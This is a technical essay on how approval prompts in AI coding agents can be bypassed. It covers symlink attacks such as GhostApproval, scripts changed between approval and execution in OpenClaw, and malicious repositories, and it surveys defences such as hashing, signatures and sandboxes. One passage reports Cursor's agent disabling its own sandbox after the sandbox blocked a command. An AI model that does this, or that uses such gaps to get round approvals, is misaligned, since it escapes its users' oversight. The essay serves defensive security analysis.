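Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues support this, because they found no measurable benefit from using a phone instead of an unsigned trusted prompt on the agent's host. The two designs gave the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone design offered to approve similar requests in advance. None of the experiments included an attacker who controlled the host's display.

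An approval needs protection against tampering when it passes through something the host does not trust, such as a message queue or the agent itself. Kodathala and colleagues found that the agent frameworks they audited store approvals as unsigned flags in a run's saved state. A host that receives such a flag can't check whether a person approved the run or someone edited the state.

A message authentication code (MAC) can sometimes replace a signature. The same secret key creates and checks a MAC, which works well between one approval service and one host. If 200 hosts share a key, an attacker who takes over one of them can forge approvals for the other 199. Giving each host its own key avoids this, but the approval service then has to manage 200 secrets. With signatures, the hosts have only public keys, which can't be used to forge approvals.

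Signatures matter most when someone outside the system has to check an approval later. Suppose `deploy.sh` deletes customer data and the developer denies having approved it. The company can produce a database entry or a MAC, but its own staff could have created either one. In the formal analysis by Kodathala and colleagues, replacing the passkey's signature with a MAC kept every property they compared except a third party's ability to verify the approval. By their reading, none of the ten agent runtimes they audited produces an approval record that a third party can verify. Processing time is no obstacle, since their software verifies a stored approval in about 0.14 milliseconds.

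*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft that has not become a standard, proposes a format for such records. The approver's device verifies the user and then signs the exact action, and an auditor can check the receipt without relying on the agent or the company that runs it. For a script, the company also has to keep the approved bytes, because a receipt that contains only a hash cannot show the auditor what the script would have done.

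## The case that an approval prompt is not a security boundary

Hashes, private copies and signatures are all ways to stop attackers from misusing an approval. Some agent makers doubt that approvals need this protection. They see the prompt as a chance for the user to catch a mistake and think protection against attackers should come from elsewhere.

They argue first that users are responsible for what they approve. Before Claude Code starts work in a folder, it asks the user to confirm that they trust the folder. A user who confirms this and later approves an edit or command there has made two decisions that the software could not have made for them. The agent's maker does not know where the folder came from or what the user wants to do with it. If the folder turns out to be malicious, the user made a bad decision, but the software did what they asked.

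The argument also depends on what an attacker can already do. Suppose malware on the developer's laptop can rewrite `deploy.sh` at 10:04. It almost certainly runs under the developer's account, so it can run code without the approval. It could add a command to the shell's startup file, which runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, or edit the approval settings, which OpenClaw, for example, keeps in the user's home folder by default. A hash check on `deploy.sh` would block only one of the malware's many ways to run code. Microsoft uses the same reasoning when it compares PowerShell's execution policies to seatbelts.

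On this view, prompts are still useful because a person who sees a command can stop an agent from making a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. Protection against deliberate attacks should come from confinement (also called sandboxing), which limits a process's access to resources such as files, the network and credentials. These limits apply whatever code the process runs, so they work even if the approver never read the script.

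Similarly, OpenClaw's documentation says approvals "reduce accidental execution risk" but are "not a per-user auth boundary". Anyone logged in to a gateway counts as a trusted operator of it, and an approved command can change any file that the host's or sandbox's permissions allow.

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, applied similar reasoning to a report about scripts from the internet. Lavi (2026), in *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw*, found that Cursor's agent could inspect an installation script and then download it again to run it, so the server could supply different code the second time. Cursor classified the report as out of scope because a user had to tell the agent to install software from an untrusted host. Lavi recommends running the copy that the agent has already inspected.

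### GhostApproval and the six vendors

Anthropic stated the argument most fully in its reply to Wiz, the security firm that found links with harmless names leading to a developer's login keys. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, quotes Anthropic's reply that the attack "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model describes the attacks that a product should withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the user had confirmed trust in the folder and then explicitly approved the edit.

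In GhostApproval, the prompt named the wrong target, and nothing changed after the approval. The dispute is still relevant to scripts that change later, because in both cases the user's approval covers an action they did not review. If a user who approved an edit to `project_settings.json` is responsible for a write to their login keys, a developer who approved `sh ./deploy.sh` is presumably responsible for whatever the script contained at 10:05.

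Wiz reported the flaw to all six vendors between February and March 2026. The products differed in whether the user had any chance to object before the write:

| Product | When the user could object | Vendor's response by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | After the write, with an Undo button | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | Before the write, but the prompt named only the link | Fixed |
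| Cursor | Before the write, but the screen named only the link | Fixed |
| Augment | Never | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Windsurf | After the write, with Accept and Reject buttons | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | Before the write, but the prompt named only the link | Disputed, though newer versions warn the user |

Anthropic's defence applies only to a product that asks before it acts. A Windsurf user could not have authorized the write, because the attacker's key was already in the login file when the buttons appeared. An Augment user saw no prompt. Both products fail even if a prompt is only meant to prevent accidents.

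The three fixes arrived about three months after Wiz's reports. Cursor's flaw was rated critical and involved more than a misleading screen. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Cursor resolved links before a write to confirm that the target was inside the project folder. If it could not resolve the path, it used the original path and wrote without approval. Security engineers generally want such a check to fail closed, which means refusing the action if the check fails or cannot be made.

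Wiz responds to Anthropic that consent requires accurate information. In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning had identified `project_settings.json` as a shell configuration file, but the approval prompt for the edit named only `project_settings.json`. The user therefore had to decide with less information than the software had. Wiz grants that Anthropic's position is coherent and does not claim to have settled the question, but notes that most of the vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. That is weak evidence about who is right, since a vendor may make an easy fix without accepting that it was responsible for the problem.

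The prompt is also hard to defend if its purpose is to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer linked to a shared settings folder a year ago and has forgotten about it. An agent that edits a file through the link will change settings for other projects. The developer could notice this if the prompt showed the real target, but not if it showed only the link's name. Similarly, a hash check catches a colleague's correction to `deploy.sh` even if nobody considers the check a security feature. So the claim that prompts are for preventing accidents is not an argument against showing the real target or comparing hashes.

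#### Claude Code's warnings since then

Wiz and Anthropic differ on when Claude Code began to warn about links. Wiz found the flaw in version 2.1.42 and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn users before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz on July 7 that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. Wiz's article does not explain why it found the flaw in 2.1.42 if 2.1.32 already had the warning. The first warning may have covered only some edits.

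Another security firm, Adversa AI, had published a similar attack on six coding agents in May under the name SymJack. Adversa says Anthropic rejected its report as out of scope and quietly strengthened the command-line version a few weeks later, according to a Korean news report from November, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026). That version now shows a link's real destination before asking for approval.

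The article also describes a newer complaint about Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installations. A researcher says that version 2.1.322 still shows only the path inside the project folder. In one test, the prompt named a file in `./helpdocs`, a link to a folder outside the project. The researcher says Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability, on the grounds that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and the details displayed in it were not part of the security control.

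If this account is accurate, it is a stronger claim than Anthropic made to Wiz, and it is hard to accept. Users can only judge an action by the details they are shown. The researcher also asks why the extension requests approval for links that lead outside the folder if trusting the folder already covers them. The request may be meant to guard against accidents, but then the user needs to see the destination.

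Until there is a fix, the researcher suggests resolving the displayed path in a terminal before approving the edit. This would expose a misleading link, but the link could still change between that check and the edit.

### What trusting a folder covers

Anthropic's argument depends on the user having trusted the folder, but the folder's contents can change afterward. Suppose a developer trusts a project on Monday, and on Wednesday an attacker takes over a colleague's account and adds a malicious link to the shared repository. The link reaches the developer's machine when the developer next fetches the latest version. The researcher in 송's article gives much the same example. Trusting a folder has the same flaw as approving `sh ./deploy.sh`, because the decision names a folder and applies to whatever it contains later. With a folder, months may pass between the user's decision and the attack.

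A defender of the argument can reply that developers accept this risk whenever they work with other people's code. Building a project or running its tests normally executes code from the repository with the developer's permissions. A developer who does that every day without reading each change has already given the project's contributors a way to run code on the developer's machine. This is a good reply for someone who was about to build the project anyway, but it has less force for someone who cloned an unfamiliar repository and asked the agent what the code does.

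Lavi makes a related objection to Cursor's decision, arguing that a compromised repository can contain installation instructions, so the user may not have knowingly chosen a suspicious host. Attackers have already used malicious repositories. The Hacker News, a security news site, described a worm called Miasma, which planted configuration files for AI agents in a Microsoft Azure repository so that its code would run when a developer opened the project. GitHub disabled 73 affected repositories. When The Hacker News reported on GhostApproval in July, it found no sign that anyone had used that flaw in a real attack.

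Vendors sometimes treat a flaw as a vulnerability even when exploiting it requires the user's trust. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), Amazon's bulletin on its GhostApproval fix, also covers a flaw that let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically. According to the bulletin, an attack works only if the user trusts the project when prompted, but Amazon still classified the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it.

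Anthropic's own decisions support both sides of this question. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious repository run code outside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic fixed it even though an attack required the user to clone the repository and start Claude Code in it. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026), Claude Code now ignores a project's own setting that would turn off permission prompts. Both decisions make sense only if a folder the user has opened can still contain something malicious.

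In another case, Anthropic treated two apparently similar reports differently. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* (2026) reports that Forever Security found that a local file opened in Claude Desktop's built-in browser could read files elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic declined that report, filed on July 23, citing the trust prompt, but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes what is probably the flaw Noma reported, in which a file from a malicious repository could read the developer's keys without a new permission prompt. Anthropic rated its severity 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it. The reports may have differed technically, but in both attacks the developer had opened a malicious project.

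Microsoft declined Forever's report about VS Code for the same reason as Anthropic, and VS Code still had no fix on October 29. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, told Help Net Security that a coding agent is unusable in a project the developer does not trust, so everyone clicks "Trust". This is a researcher's impression, not a measurement. But if refusing makes the product useless, a click on "Trust" is weak evidence of what the user has examined.

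### Who writes the script and whose authority runs it

The claim about what an attacker can already do is easier to test than the one about responsibility. It compares what the person or program that changes a script can do without the approval with what the script can do once it runs. If the two are equal, the approval adds nothing for the attacker to steal. In the deploy example, the comparison comes out differently depending on who makes the edit at 10:04:

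| Who can change `deploy.sh` | Whose authority runs it | What the writer gains if the approval covers the changed script |
|---|---|---|
| Malware under the developer's account | The developer's, on the same machine | Little, because it can already run code as the developer |
| The same malware | A separate deployment host's | Access to the servers that this host controls |
| A repository contributor | The developer's | Whatever the developer's account can reach |
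| An agent confined to the project folder | The developer's, outside confinement | Files, network access and credentials that confinement had kept from it |

The argument is right about the first row, with one small exception. Some deployments require the developer to type a password or touch a hardware key to unlock the credentials. Malware that cannot do either could change the script and wait for the developer to unlock them for an approved run.

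In the other rows, the writer has less authority than the script will have. The malware on the laptop may be unable to log in to the deployment host, but it can run commands there if the host takes the script from a folder shared with the laptop. A contributor may have no way to affect the developer's machine except by proposing changes to one repository. An approval that covers the changed script gives both of them access they could not otherwise get, unless the developer would have run their code anyway.

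The confined agent is the clearest case, and published flaws show that the difference in authority matters. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) describes one in Claude Code, where commands ran in a sandbox and the main application ran outside it. Neither could on its own write outside the project folder without approval, but together they could, because a sandboxed command could create a link that the application would follow. Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, lists version 2.1.64 as the fix. Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* reports a comparable flaw on macOS, in which confined code redirected an edit that an unconfined tool then made.

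In these cases, the user was never asked to approve the write outside the folder, whereas in GhostApproval the user had approved an edit. Anthropic may be drawing this distinction, counting an escape as a vulnerability only if nobody approved it. But if a confined process can reach the rest of the machine only by getting an approval, the approval prompt is part of the confinement. An attacker who can misuse the approval has escaped, as has one who found a bug in the sandbox.

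An agent without a sandbox is harder to place in the table. Its file permissions resemble those of the malware in the first row, but it may be allowed to edit `deploy.sh` freely and still need approval to run it. If the host accepts an approval given before the edit, the agent gains the ability to run code of its choice. The comparison should therefore be based on what the agent can do without asking, since the name of its account can be misleading.

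OpenClaw's published position allows for this difference. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25474* (2026) reproduces an OpenClaw advisory about a working directory that could change between approval and execution. The advisory repeats that a shared gateway is not meant to separate mutually hostile users, but says that "approval integrity is still a security boundary" for commands an operator has reviewed.

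This is compatible with the documentation's statement that approvals are not a per-user boundary. Suppose Ana and Ben are both operators of one gateway. OpenClaw's makers do not promise to protect Ana from Ben, who can send commands of his own, but they do aim to ensure that the command Ana reviewed is the one that runs. The documentation also says that OpenClaw refuses to run a script it has bound to an approval if the script changes before execution. The makers thus accept part of the view that prompts are not a boundary, but they do not conclude that a changed script is the user's problem.

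### Confinement and the actions that leave it

Unlike any method of binding, confinement does not depend on anyone having judged the script correctly. Suppose the host runs `deploy.sh` in a container that holds the project folder and a login key for the test server, `web1`, but no key for the live server, `web2`. At 10:04 something changes `web1` to `web2` in the script. Even if nobody compares hashes, the deployment fails because the script cannot log in to `web2`. The container would also limit the damage from a harmful line that the developer overlooked at 10:00, or from a git hook that nobody thought to examine.

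The protection covers only the parts of a product that run inside the sandbox. rulestack (2026), in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect*, points out that Claude Code runs shell commands inside its sandbox but runs its file tools outside it. (The flaw that article describes appears to be the one Jha reported.) A user who knows the agent has a sandbox could easily assume it covers edits too.

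The agent may also be able to turn the sandbox off. In Forever's test of Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved the command with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Help Net Security reports that the attack did not work every time and that Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1. Confinement can replace approvals only if something other than the agent controls the sandbox's settings.

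Most agents also need to do some things that confinement is meant to prevent. A deployment has to reach a server, and an installation may have to change files outside the project. OpenClaw's documentation describes its approvals as the guardrail for letting "a sandboxed agent run commands on a real host", so the user is asked for approval when a command would run outside the sandbox.

Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a day. A good sandbox might let 190 of them run without a prompt, because they only read and change files in the project. The remaining ten need a network connection, a login key or access to the host, so they go to the developer. With ten prompts instead of 200, the developer has more time for each decision. But those ten commands could also do the most damage, and the sandbox that made the other 190 safe does not limit them. Advice to rely on confinement instead of prompts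 does not explain how to secure these ten.

A team can limit the damage by confining approved commands too. The host could run `deploy.sh` in a new container with a temporary key for `web1`, rather than with all of the developer's permissions, and store the container's settings in the approval record with the script's hash. The approval then grants access to one server, and a change that gets past the hash check can misuse only that access. However, someone has to work out which permissions each kind of job needs, and a container with too few will break legitimate deployments. Teams under time pressure often respond by granting more access than necessary.

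Even a tightly restricted container cannot distinguish between two scripts that need the same permissions. A script that deploys to the live site needs permission to replace the site's files, and a version of `deploy.sh` that replaces them all with blank pages needs no additional access. The container would allow both versions, so the host has to compare the script it is about to run with the one the developer approved.

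## Can a system identify everything an approved script will run?

To compare a script with its approved version, a host has to know which files to compare. The command `sh ./deploy.sh` names one file, but other commands name their scripts less plainly, and many scripts use files that the command doesn't mention. OpenClaw is a well-documented test of how much a system can identify, because researchers found things that its approvals had left out throughout the spring of 2026, and its makers published each flaw with the version that fixed it.

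### OpenClaw's approval plan

OpenClaw's gateway can have a command run on its own machine or on a paired one, called a node. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a privileged process on each node that checks each command against the allowlist, checks whether someone has approved it, and runs it. Unless the command runs in a sandbox, it has full access to the machine's files and processes.

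When a command needs approval to run on a node, the node first prepares a plan. The node does this because only it can resolve `/home/dev/site` on its own disk. The gateway stores the plan with the approval and later forwards it to the node. According to OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.6.9, an approval on a node binds the exact argument list and the resolved working directory. Where they apply, it also binds the environment variables, the program's full path and one script file.

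### What earlier versions left out

OpenClaw added several of those items only after someone reported them missing. The table lists the flaws by the version that fixed them. The last column gives each flaw's public identifier, either a CVE number or a GitHub advisory number.

| Fixed in | What an approval left unbound | What the fix added | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.25 | The destination of a working directory that is a symbolic link | Refusal of such directories | CVE-2026-32043 |
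| 2026.2.26 | The destination of a link higher up in the path | A fixed plan, and refusal of parent links that can be repointed | CVE-2026-27545 |
| 2026.2.26 | Environment variables | A required binding that includes a hash of them | CVE-2026-32058 |
| 2026.3.1 | The program behind a bare name such as `sh` | The program's real path | CVE-2026-31997 |
| 2026.3.8 | The script's contents | A record of the contents, compared before the run | CVE-2026-32921 |
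| 2026.3.11 | Scripts run by programs that OpenClaw did not recognize | Refusal unless OpenClaw can bind exactly one local file | CVE-2026-32978 |
| 2026.3.28 | The program inside a wrapper, when the user chose to allow it always | Approval of the inner program instead of the wrapper | GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx |
| 2026.4.2 | Local scripts run through `pnpm dlx` | The kind of binding that `pnpm exec` already had | GHSA-w6wx-jq6j-6mcj |

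Positive Technologies explains that in the working-directory flaw, the gateway compared the folder's path as text, while the node resolved the path when it ran the command. Suppose `/home/dev/site` is a link to version 1 of the project, and something points it at version 2 after approval. The approved text has not changed, but `./deploy.sh` now refers to a different file.

Refusing a working directory that is itself a link left the folders above it unchecked. If `/home/dev` is a link, repointing it has the same effect as repointing the working directory, even though `site` is an ordinary folder. GCVE's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026) records that the next release fixed this and also introduced the approval plan.

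Before version 2026.2.26, someone with the identifier of an approved request could also, in some setups, reuse the request with different environment variables, which can change which programs run. Git, for example, starts the program named in `GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF` when it compares versions of a file, and the fix blocked that variable. According to OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026), OpenClaw also removed a fallback that had accepted approvals in an older format without the full binding. The flaw mattered only to people who ran commands on a node and relied on approvals to guarantee what ran there. Most people who use OpenClaw alone with its default settings don't do this.

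A command that starts with `sh` doesn't specify which folder `sh` is in, so the system searches a list of folders called PATH and runs the first match. The 2026.2.25 release had begun resolving programs given by path, but programs given by bare name could still be substituted. If a new program called `sh` appeared at 10:04 in a folder near the top of the list, the host would run that one. GCVE's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) describes the fix, which ties the approval to the program's real path. A path doesn't identify a program's contents, so current versions also hash any program file that is writable, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*.

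The same release, 2026.3.1, introduced a new flaw in code meant to protect approvals. The code rewrote the arguments of some wrappers, which are commands that start another command, as `sh -c` does with a line of shell text. In an example from GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026), someone approves `echo SAFE` and the rewritten command runs a different local script. Version 2026.3.2 fixed this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a similar flaw. Before version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw could approve one argument list for a shell wrapper and then build a different one for the run. Such a mismatch can occur without an attacker changing anything on disk, so a system that needs to rewrite a command should do it before the approver sees it.

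Wrappers also made the approval prompt show different text from what ran. OpenClaw recognized wrappers by file name alone and displayed only the text inside them. Someone could give another program the name of a familiar shell, and the approver would see harmless shell text while the host ran that program. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) lists 2026.3.11 as the fixed version. Since then, according to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp*, OpenClaw has bound approvals to the exact arguments and shown the inner text only as a secondary preview. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes a later flaw in which the prompt shortened very long commands, so an approver could accept a harmless beginning without seeing the rest. Version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

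In early March, an approval still did not cover the script itself, though it covered almost everything around it. According to GitLab, OpenClaw's developers added a check for shell scripts and a few other kinds on March 7. The next day, the maintainers found that it missed scripts run by bun and deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The developers added both on March 9. The advisory calls this a complete fix, but it covered only the programs the developers had listed.

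### Refusing what cannot be bound

The list omitted tsx and jiti, which run scripts written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript. According to OSV, OpenClaw looked for a script file only in commands that started an interpreter on the list. For `tsx ./run.ts`, it found none and stored no record of the script's contents. It then had nothing to compare before the run, so it skipped the check and ran the command.

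Adding two more names would have fixed the reported cases and left the next interpreter unprotected. OpenClaw's developers added some, but they also changed what happens when the search fails. In simplified form:

```
before 2026.3.11, at approval:
    if the interpreter is on the list:
        record the script's contents
before 2026.3.11, at the run:
    if there is a record and the script differs from it: refuse
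    otherwise: run

from 2026.3.11, at approval:
    if the command starts an interpreter:
        if it does not identify exactly one local file: refuse
        record that file's contents
```

The old version let a script through unchecked when there was a gap in the developers' knowledge, whereas the new version refuses the script, and someone will notice and report the refusal. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27159* (2026) describes the more general flaw behind the change, which was that OpenClaw accepted approvals for commands even when it could not tie them to a single script.

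Under this rule, OpenClaw refuses approved runs of package scripts, code typed directly into a command, and commands that may load several files. Package scripts include `npm run deploy`, which looks up `deploy` in the project's settings file and runs whatever command it finds there. Many JavaScript projects start nearly everything this way. For these commands, OpenClaw's documentation suggests a sandbox, a separate host, or a setting under which the owner trusts the command in advance. The last option is the easiest, but an owner who turns approvals off to get `npm run deploy` working also loses the check on every script that OpenClaw could have bound.

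The rule can also fail to apply. pnpm is a package manager for JavaScript, and its `dlx` command normally downloads a package and runs it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w6wx-jq6j-6mcj* (2026), someone could still replace a local script started with `pnpm dlx` without invalidating the approval. OpenClaw fixed this flaw three weeks after the change. One plausible reason for the flaw is that a rule about interpreters works only if the software can tell that a command starts one. The developers no longer need to know how to bind every interpreter, but they still need to recognize each one. To avoid this, OpenClaw would have to treat every unfamiliar program as a possible interpreter, and it would then refuse many ordinary tools.

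A more basic limit is that the rule applies to the command, not to the script's contents. OpenClaw refuses `npm run deploy` as a command, but it can bind `sh ./deploy.sh` even if that script contains `npm run deploy`. An approver who reads the script can see that line, but not the command that npm will look up and run.

OpenClaw's documentation calls file binding "intentionally best-effort" and not a full model of how every interpreter finds its code. One omission it lists is the startup files that a login shell reads before it does anything else. When an automatic reviewer handles requests, OpenClaw therefore sends commands that use a login shell to a person. But unless that person looks at the startup files, they know no more about them than the automatic reviewer would have.

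There is also a gap in time on a node, because the stored plan for an approved shell command does not identify every program in the shell text. The node identifies the rest only when the approved command arrives. If the command starts `rsync`, a tool for copying files, and something installs a different `rsync` after the approval but before the command arrives, the node would identify the new one. OpenClaw's later checks would only confirm that the new one stays the same.

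### What the number of advisories shows

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, by the part of the system each one affected. They assigned 77 (16%) to the part that decides which commands may run, 121 to the gateway's network connections, and 119 to the links to chat services. Nine of the advisories described above, all of which OpenClaw had published by April 7, concern commands or scripts that could change between approval and execution. Those nine make up about 2% of the 470 advisories and at most 12% of the 77.

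Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the 77 to a related mistake. OpenClaw tried to recognize commands by their text, but attackers can write the same command in many ways. For example, many command-line tools accept shortened options, so a filter for `--output` may miss `--outp`. BusyBox packs hundreds of small tools into a single program, so it is hard to tell from the program's name what will run. An allowlist and a binding both depend on software interpreting a command as well as the shell does.

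*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code scanners could automatically find the kinds of source-code flaws described in 446 of the 602 advisories published by May 15. The researchers wrote scanning rules based on the 229 older advisories and tested them on the 217 newer ones. CodeQL found 13.8% of the newer flaws (about 30) with its standard security rules and 75.1% (about 163) with the new rules. On live code, however, the new rules raised so many false alarms that people had to do much of the sorting. Scanners of this kind find code that resembles an earlier mistake, so they would probably have struggled with tsx, where the mistake was a name missing from a list.

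Neither study measures how often anyone exploited a flaw. Advisory counts generally depend on how much attention researchers give a product, so a lower count would not necessarily mean that OpenClaw was safer. Of the 470 advisories, 73 came from one coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in the twelve days after it. One researcher, tdjackey, reported at least four of the nine approval flaws, including the one about script contents, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026) credits to tdjackey.

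The totals also depend on how people count. Two advisories came out of the change in 2026.3.11, and they describe the fix in almost the same way. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of agents with OpenClaw as its case study, found more than 100 advisories in public trackers after five months. Security vendors using other counting rules reported larger numbers. Severity ratings also vary. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) rates the working-directory flaw 7.5 out of 10, while Positive Technologies rates it 5.9 on a newer version of the same scale.

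A high number of advisories therefore does not mean that OpenClaw's approvals are worse than those of a product with none. Several other products also failed to bind approvals in the tests by Kodathala and colleagues. The advisories are more useful as a list of things to bind, because other agents that run shell commands will face the same links, variables, search paths and interpreters.

### The rest of what `deploy.sh` runs

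Suppose a system has bound everything in the table. The developer approves `sh ./deploy.sh` at 10:00, and the script now does a little more than before:

```
#!/bin/sh
. ./settings.sh                  # sets HOST
python3 tools/build_index.py     # imports a library called markdown
curl -fsS https://assets.example.com/banner.json -o build/banner.json
rsync -a build/ "$HOST:/srv/www/"
```

A hash of `deploy.sh` covers only these lines, not anything they refer to, so an edit to `settings.sh` can still send the site to the live server.

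The Python program has the same problem with its `markdown` library, which is usually in a folder outside the project, where a routine update can replace it. Python also searches the program's own folder first, so a new file called `tools/markdown.py` would run in place of the real library. A system that stored a hash of each known file at 10:00 would not detect the new file, because the known files would all still match.

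The `curl` line downloads a file that does not exist on the host at 10:00, so the system has nothing to hash. The file contains data rather than code, but if the site shows the banner on every page, whoever controls the server decides what visitors see. The script also relies on the programs `python3`, `curl` and `rsync`, but the script's hash covers only their names.

Software that reads a script and lists its dependencies may work for a simple script like this one. It can't find every dependency in general, because a script can work out a file's name while it runs, for example from the date or from a server's reply. Even determining whether a script will ever load a particular file, such as `extra.sh`, is impossible in general. If a tool could do this for every script, someone could write a script that runs another program and loads `extra.sh` only after that program finishes. The tool's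 answer would then reveal whether the other program ever finishes, and it follows from work Alan Turing published in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

That result rules out a tool that always answers correctly, but a tool could still list the dependencies of scripts that write out every file name in full and refuse the rest, as OpenClaw does with commands. Another approach is to trace a trial run and record every file the script opens. But the trace covers only the path the script took that time, and the script has to run before anyone has approved it.

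### Binding the folder, the system or the network

Instead of finding each dependency, a system can bind everything within some boundary, whether or not the script uses it.

The smallest useful boundary is the project folder. The host lists every file in it with its path, permissions and hash, adds the destination of each symbolic link, and hashes the sorted list. This detects the edit to `settings.sh` and the new file `tools/markdown.py`, since adding a file changes the list. It does not detect an update to the real library, which is outside the folder.

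A folder's hash also changes for harmless reasons. If a test server writes to a log file in the project folder, the hash will change every few seconds. The team can exclude the log, but then it has to be sure that the script never reads it. Hashing 2 GB of build output at 500 MB per second also takes four seconds, and a file hashed early can change before the host finishes the rest.

A read-only snapshot avoids the last problem. Some file systems can freeze the state of a folder almost instantly, without copying the files, by keeping the old data when a file later changes. The host takes the snapshot when the request arrives and runs the script from it at 10:05, so edits to the original have no effect. The script can't write `build/banner.json` into a read-only folder, so it needs somewhere else to put its output. Like the folder's hash, the snapshot leaves out anything stored outside the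 folder.

A container image covers more, because it can include the project, the Python library, and the programs `sh`, `python3`, `curl` and `rsync`, all identified by one digest. But the host can also supply inputs when the container starts, such as variables, login keys and folders. If the host passes in the live project folder so that the script can work on the latest files, the digest no longer covers `settings.sh`. The approval therefore has to include the container's settings as well as the image.

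Those settings have been a weak point in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 advisories about the boundary between its containers and the host. They found that OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself, so protection depended on the container software's configuration. Some of the settings came from the agent's own tool calls, and an agent that can choose which folders its container receives can undo much of what the image's digest guarantees.

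None of these methods prevents what a script downloads from changing after approval. The same study describes a malicious skill that claimed to provide financial data. Its files contained no harmful program, but its instructions told users to install a helper first, and the harmful code was on outside servers. Every file in the skill could have matched its approved hash. OpenClaw's command approvals would not have helped either, because the user installed the helper by hand.

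Cutting off the network prevents downloads, but `deploy.sh` needs a connection to copy the site. The host could allow connections only to `web1`, but the download would then fail, so someone would have to fetch the banner before the approval and store it with the other files. Limiting the network also does not prevent changes on the local disk.

| What the host does | `settings.sh` | The Python library | `banner.json` |
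|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes `deploy.sh` | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hashes the whole folder | Covered | Covered only if it is in the folder | Not covered |
| Runs from a read-only snapshot of the folder | Covered | Covered only if it is in the folder | Not covered |
| Runs a container image identified by digest | Covered if the image includes the project | Covered | Not covered |
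| Allows connections only to `web1` | Not covered | Not covered | The download fails |

An image combined with a network limit covers all three columns, provided the banner is already in the image. But while the developer could read the five lines of `deploy.sh` before approving it, nobody reads the thousands of files in an image. The digest guarantees that those files stay the same, but the developer has to trust whoever built the image about what they contain. That may be reasonable for a library that millions of people use, but it is less reasonable for a file the agent wrote ten minutes earlier, so the approval prompt should separate the two and show which files are new since the last approved image.

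A team can also make the approved step smaller. The agent could first build the site in a container without login keys for any server, where a bad library or banner can damage only the build. The host would then freeze the finished `build` folder, and the developer would approve a single command that copies this folder to `web1`. That command needs no helper script, Python library or download. Before approving the command, the developer can open the finished site in a browser, which many people would find easier than reading the code that produced it. But a browser shows only what the pages do at that moment, so a harmful change that takes effect later could still get through.

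## How long should an approval last?

Even a command as simple as copying a finished `build` folder to `web1` has to run again whenever the site changes. If each approval covers only one run, the developer gets another prompt every time. A standing approval also covers later runs, so the developer answers only once.

People who favor one-use approvals argue that a developer who has read one version of a script knows nothing about the next. Those who favor standing approvals reply that developers stop reading prompts when they get too many, so under a strict rule they approve many scripts with little review.

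According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of the 15 production systems with run-time approvals ask the user to approve single commands or calls. Others ask for approval of a whole plan, or only when a command would leave a sandbox. Approving single commands creates many prompts, and users of Claude Code and OpenClaw can avoid some of them by choosing "don't ask again" or "allow always".

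### What a standing approval refers to

The protection a standing approval gives depends on what the software stores when the user makes that choice:

| The approval stores | Example | Later changes it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A name | A tool called `site-tools` | Any change to the command or program behind the name |
| A path | `/home/dev/site/deploy.sh` | New contents, or another file at the same path |
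| A command pattern | `sh ./deploy.sh *` | New contents, and new arguments such as a different server |
| A hash of the script | `sha256:9c4e...12` | Changes to helper files, libraries and downloads, and to arguments unless the approval also stores them |

In OpenClaw, a standing approval is an allowlist entry containing a name or path pattern for the program, an optional pattern for its arguments, and details of its last use. The documented fields include no script hash or expiry date. One example in the documentation allows `python3` to run only with the argument `safe.py`. If `safe.py` changes after a one-use approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it, but nothing in the allowlist entry would reveal the change. A user who clicks "allow always" therefore gives up both the prompt and the check on the file's contents.

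An owner can limit this with two settings. One makes OpenClaw ask about every command, even those it has saved approvals for. The other requires a new approval whenever a command contains code typed directly after an interpreter's name, and choosing "allow always" for such a command saves no entry.

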